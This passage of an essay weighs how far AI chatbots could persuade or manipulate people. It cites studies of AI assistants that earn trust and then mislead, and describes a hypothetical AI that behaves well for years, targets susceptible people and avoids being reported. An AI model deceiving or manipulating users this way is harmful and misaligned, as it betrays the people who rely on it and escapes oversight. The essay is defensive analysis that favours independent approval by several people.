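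Machines may come to have both advantages. Many people already talk to the same chatbot every day about their health, work and marriage. They may also assume that a large company wouldn't let its product suggest anything really dangerous, as the Sydney students assumed about the university. Few people can be deeply hypnotized, but most can come to trust an adviser who is usually right. A chatbot can also maintain relationships with millions of people at once, while Nielsen had only one cellmate to work on.

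*Learning to Lie* (2025) tested what happens when an AI uses trust it has earned. An AI assistant helped 25 teams of people honestly for ten rounds of a task, then tried to mislead them for the next fifteen. The teams scored worse than their first ten rounds had predicted. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment with 233 people in which AI systems with hidden aims shifted choices about purchases and personal conflicts. A system given only a manipulative aim shifted choices about as much as one that also had established psychological strategies. The results fit the idea that the adviser's position matters more than any special technique.

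Trust is also easy to lose. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against people who make decisions with AI, argues that a few conspicuous mistakes quickly erode trust in an AI, because that trust is based on its performance. But a smarter persuader would make fewer visible mistakes, and could behave perfectly for years before making the one request that mattered. Human con artists also build trust before exploiting it, but they can't wait as long for each victim.

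A machine lacks some of what gave human relationships their influence. Hardrup was in prison with Nielsen, and Milgram's experimenter stood in the room. A chatbot's user can stop the conversation, at least if they have other people to talk to. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by an everyday chatbot barely swayed voters, although their contact with it was hardly an intense relationship.

This is the strongest reason to expect a smarter machine to get people to do more than hypnotists could, and the failure of trance doesn't weaken it. But someone who acts on a trusted machine's advice has been persuaded or deceived. The machine would not need to override their will, and its success wouldn't show that it could.

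### One person in a hundred

How dangerous a persuader is also depends on whether it needs to win over any one person in a large group or everyone in a small one. Suppose an approach succeeds with one person in 100, and people respond independently. The chance of winning over at least one of 500 people is then about 99 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), while the chance of winning over all five people in a group of five is one in ten billion (0.01⁵). The table adds two higher success rates, also invented.

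| Success rate | One particular person | At least one of 500 | All of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 99.3% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | Almost 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | Almost 100% | 3% |

If anyone will do, for instance to post a parcel or open an account, a persuader hardly needs to be more persuasive than it is in the first row. But a persuader that needs five particular officials to agree will rarely succeed until it can persuade most people. Requiring several people to approve a dangerous act is therefore a good defence, even against a persuader much better than any human.

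The figure of one in ten billion assumes that the five officials respond independently. If they have the same training and rely on the same AI adviser, whatever persuades one may well persuade the rest, and the chance could be far higher. Independence also matters for repeated attempts on one person. If each attempt has a separate 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63 per cent of the time. But if the 1 per cent rate arises because one person in 100 is susceptible and the others never are, 100 attempts work no better than one.

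A persuader may also be able to tell in advance who is susceptible. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied games in which an adversary controls the rewards. They found that a simple model of how people normally play predicted how far the adversary could steer them (*r* = −0.60). About 36 per cent of people resisted. A persuader could use such a forecast to approach only the few of the 500 who seem most susceptible.

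This would also reduce its risk of being caught. Of 500 people approached at random, about 495 would refuse, and if each of them had just a 1 per cent chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody reported it would be less than 1 per cent. Human recruiters of spies have always had this problem, and an AI would too, unless its approaches looked so much like ordinary conversation that the people who refused noticed nothing to report.
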